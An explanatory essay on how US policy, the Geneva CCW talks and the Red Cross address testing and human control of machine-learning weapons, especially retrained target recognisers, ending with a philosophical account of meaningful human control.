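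It is hard to say when a retrained network differs substantially from the previous version. Retraining can change every parameter slightly with almost no effect on behaviour, or it can cause a weapon to attack a vehicle it would previously have ignored, without any change to the code. Comparing the two versions' behaviour would therefore be more informative than comparing their software. The directive's list allows for this, because new targets can trigger a review even if the algorithm is the same.

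The more detailed testing rules fit written logic better than learned behaviour. Testers must identify a weapon's operating states and the transitions between them. They must test each new or revised state, and may have to retest the whole system if the transitions change. For the Patriot, a list of firing modes and launcher states would have shown that an order to ready the launchers could lead straight to a launch. But retraining a recogniser may change what a weapon selects without changing its states or the order in which it searches, selects and attacks. The general duty to test changes would cover retraining, but it gives testers much less guidance on what to look for.

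The directive also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This matters in war because an enemy who learns that a recogniser ignores trucks under a certain kind of net will use more of those nets. But the old version stays in use while engineers test the new one, so more testing means a slower update. The X-62A team could retrain its agents almost daily because a separate, unchanged protection system kept the aircraft within its limits, whereas no comparable system can check whether the target a recogniser has picked is a military truck.

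The directive doesn't expressly permit or forbid a weapon that keeps learning in use. The duty to test changes seems to count against such a weapon, because nobody could test a change it made during its mission. A developer might reply that testers had approved the learning process, along with firm limits on what it could alter. The text doesn't clearly exclude that argument. A short rule, such as "the model must be frozen before fielding", would settle the question.

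Before a weapon is fielded, officials must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in its environment, its input data and how people use it. Monitoring is easier for cars, since a taxi fleet sends back recordings from millions of miles. A weapon may see little use in peacetime. In wartime, a drone without a data link destroys its data when it hits something, so engineers may have to retrain the system on the cases in which it did not attack.

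In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause does not extend to the section on testing.

### A revision with a 90-day deadline

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, still dated the directive's latest update to January 2023. On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and no new version appears to have become public since.

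The revision might move in the same direction as the memorandum, which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent weapons from attacking American troops and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into a friendly-fire incident so that the host country restricts American use of its bases or airspace. Tests for ordinary accidents would miss this possibility.

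CSIS wants a broader definition of an autonomous weapon, and discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. At present, an army might be able to retrain software that only recommends targets to a human operator without triggering the review for autonomous weapons. The loss of the Tornado is a good argument for including such software, because the Patriot crew relied almost entirely on a computer's classification when they approved the launch.

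Other limits on military AI have come from outside the directive. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided in January 2026 to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. A supplier's contract is a weak substitute for public rules, since the next supplier may not object. But the dispute suggests that the company did not consider the directive a sufficient limit.

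### What the experts agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, which gives each a veto.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days of formal meetings on a possible agreement. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report containing what diplomats call "elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for an agreement that might or might not be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a preparatory meeting, of which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript. The elements

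- describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- confirm that the law of armed conflict applies to such weapons
- require human judgement and control, and specify how people exercise them
- list ways of reducing risk throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand its use and expected effects
- cover responsibility and accountability.

An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes the weapons as combinations of components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This definition covers both learned recognisers and written criteria, so it rightly does not treat learning as a requirement for autonomy. The summary by In den Bosch includes no separate rule for retraining or for learning in use. Both would presumably come under the measures for reducing risk, which leave the details to each government.

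The draft's wording on human control took years to negotiate. In March 2026, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, an Indian news site, quoted it as "context appropriate human judgment and control". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares similar phrases from elsewhere. Britain's defence ministry writes of "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another, and NATO writes of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Governments can agree on such phrases because "appropriate" leaves open how much control is enough. None of these phrases would help an engineer decide whether a retrained recogniser needed 1,000 test images or 100,000.

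Austria's delegate said the result fell well short of expectations because a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and changed others at the last minute. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations.

### The Red Cross case against unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a binding treaty with outright bans. In 2021 it proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for a very similar ban.

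The argument for a ban starts from the legal duties of attackers, who must choose military targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions to reduce it. Each duty requires them to predict the weapon's effects, and a commander who can't say what a weapon will hit can't weigh the harm. On this view, an unpredictable weapon is already unlawful in almost any use, and a ban would only state this explicitly before such a weapon is built. The clearest example is a weapon that changes its own targeting criteria during use, because predictions based on earlier tests may no longer apply.

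How the ban would apply to a frozen recogniser is less clear. All weapons are unpredictable to some extent. A gunner can't predict where a particular shell will land, only how widely shells scatter. Likewise, testers can measure how often a recogniser makes mistakes but can't predict which vehicles it will misidentify. If "predict" means forecasting each action, the ban would cover practically every learned weapon. If it means knowing the error rate, a developer could comply by running enough realistic tests.

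But the comparison with a shell is not quite fair to the Red Cross. A shell's errors cluster around the point where the gunner aimed, while a recogniser's errors can occur anywhere the drone flies. The recogniser's errors can also repeat, because every drone with the same software may mistake the same kind of tractor for a gun. A commander can therefore make a usable forecast from a known error rate only if the weapon is also limited in where and for how long it searches. Even a good recogniser is hard to defend without such limits. If they are in place, a ban based on error rates would be demanding but workable.

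In August 2026, before the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep the existing elements, above all the definition. Its article on its proposals (ICRC, 2026) adds two rules for a future treaty. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the second would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The second rule would exclude a school that soldiers are firing from, because it is a military target only while they use it that way.

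This second rule suits the weaknesses of learned recognition unusually well, because software can often identify an object from camera images but can seldom determine what people are using it for. The rule would also have excluded the gas station in Zaporizhzhia as a target without any debate about the drone's software. The military disadvantage is that armies could attack targets such as bridges and occupied buildings only with weapons that people direct.

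### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts' report went to a review conference of the convention's members, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Most governments there wanted to begin negotiating a binding treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Edwards quotes the coalition's figure of 130 countries in favour of binding rules, so the totals depend on what a government has to endorse to be counted.

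Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. He favours a treaty and criticises the result, but his account is the most detailed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, brackets marked all its main parts as disputed. On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed.

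The conference ended that day, 21 November, with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, a legal news site, the expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only after that whether the instrument should be binding.

Russia had argued in September that existing law already covers these weapons fully, that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. That matches the US directive, which sets up a procedure for reviewing weapons without ruling any out.

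The majority replied that the people who wrote the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria also warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Russia's argument is hard to fault for some attacks, because the existing ban on attacking civilian objects already covers a drone sent to a working gas station. But existing law doesn't specify what evidence a commander needs about a recogniser, or whether tests of last month's version count for this month's. Countries that want to obey the law could reasonably give different answers. Weapons that use machine learning widen this gap because engineers can change them so often.

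Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", given that consensus rules made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the outcome, and Løvold concluded that governments serious about protecting people will have to work elsewhere. Governments have previously negotiated treaties outside this convention, banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Another such treaty could be stricter and quicker to negotiate, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

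### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

The Red Cross and many governments want to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The phrase spread partly because it was vague. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control their actions if they respond to reasons and the process that produces their actions is their own.

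Their account has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the reasons for an action disappear, the system should stop. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

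Neither condition requires a person to press a button. A system may fail both if its operator approves launches without understanding them, and an unsupervised machine could in principle meet both. This fits the Patriot case, where a person's approval contributed little. The same account extends to driverless cars.

Suppose an army's weapon uses image recognition to attack military trucks, but misses those hidden under camouflage nets. Engineers retrain it on new pictures in which every vehicle under a net is military. The new version finds 95 per cent of the hidden trucks and passes its tests. But it has partly learned to recognise nets, so it may attack the hay trailers that local farmers cover with nets.

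The new version fails the tracking condition. The reason to attack is that a vehicle is military, but the recogniser responds to nets, which merely appeared with military vehicles in the training pictures. Engineers could discover the problem by changing one thing at a time, putting a net on a farm trailer and taking one off a military truck. The same kind of experiment can reveal that a driving network brakes for the dashboard light. Even if the old version passed the tracking condition, that finding doesn't apply to the retrained one.

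Tracing also needs renewing after an update. An officer may have studied the old version's failures and learned where not to use it. If an update arrives overnight with a note about "improved detection of camouflaged vehicles", she understands a version the drone no longer uses. Someone would have to explain the new weaknesses to her before the drone switches to the new version. Freezing the model helps because the system she has studied stays the same.

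The tracing condition concerns what a system can do and what effects it may have. A person can learn a good deal about both from tests, training data and limits on use, even though critics can object that nobody understands a network whose parameters even the engineers can't read. The more serious difficulty is that people can be wrong about how much they understand. The officer who reads a score of 95 per cent may believe that she knows the system, and so may the engineers who tested it. A regulator could more easily check whether she has read the results than whether she has interpreted them correctly.

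The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons matter. A drone that carries out an order to bomb a gas station responds well to its commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the relevant reasons include moral and legal ones, so a machine that serves a criminal order does not meet the condition. But then people have to agree on those reasons before anyone can test whether a machine responds to them. People mostly agree on them for a school bus, but enemies at war, or even allies, may disagree about how much harm to civilians is excessive. For the same reason, engineers can test how well a system recognises nets and tractors much more easily than how well it judges proportionality.

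Some supporters of a treaty would object that the account is too permissive because a drone that nobody can recall might satisfy it. If the drone had tested well and its area was small, it could destroy a truck and meet the philosophers' conditions even though no person had decided to destroy that particular truck. Someone who thinks the people in the truck are owed a human decision will not accept good engineering as a substitute. Better evidence about retrained networks would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the morality of killing.

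Finally, large organisations split the understanding that tracing requires among different people. One team selects the data, another trains the network, a third tests it, and an officer or fleet manager uses it. Each may understand their part while nobody understands the whole system's effect, much as different organisations held the facts needed to predict the Tornado shootdown. Britain's Act partly addresses this for cars by making an authorised company legally responsible for how its vehicles drive, so an injured pedestrian does not have to work out which engineer was responsible. But someone inside the company still has to notice when a retrained car starts to ignore something.
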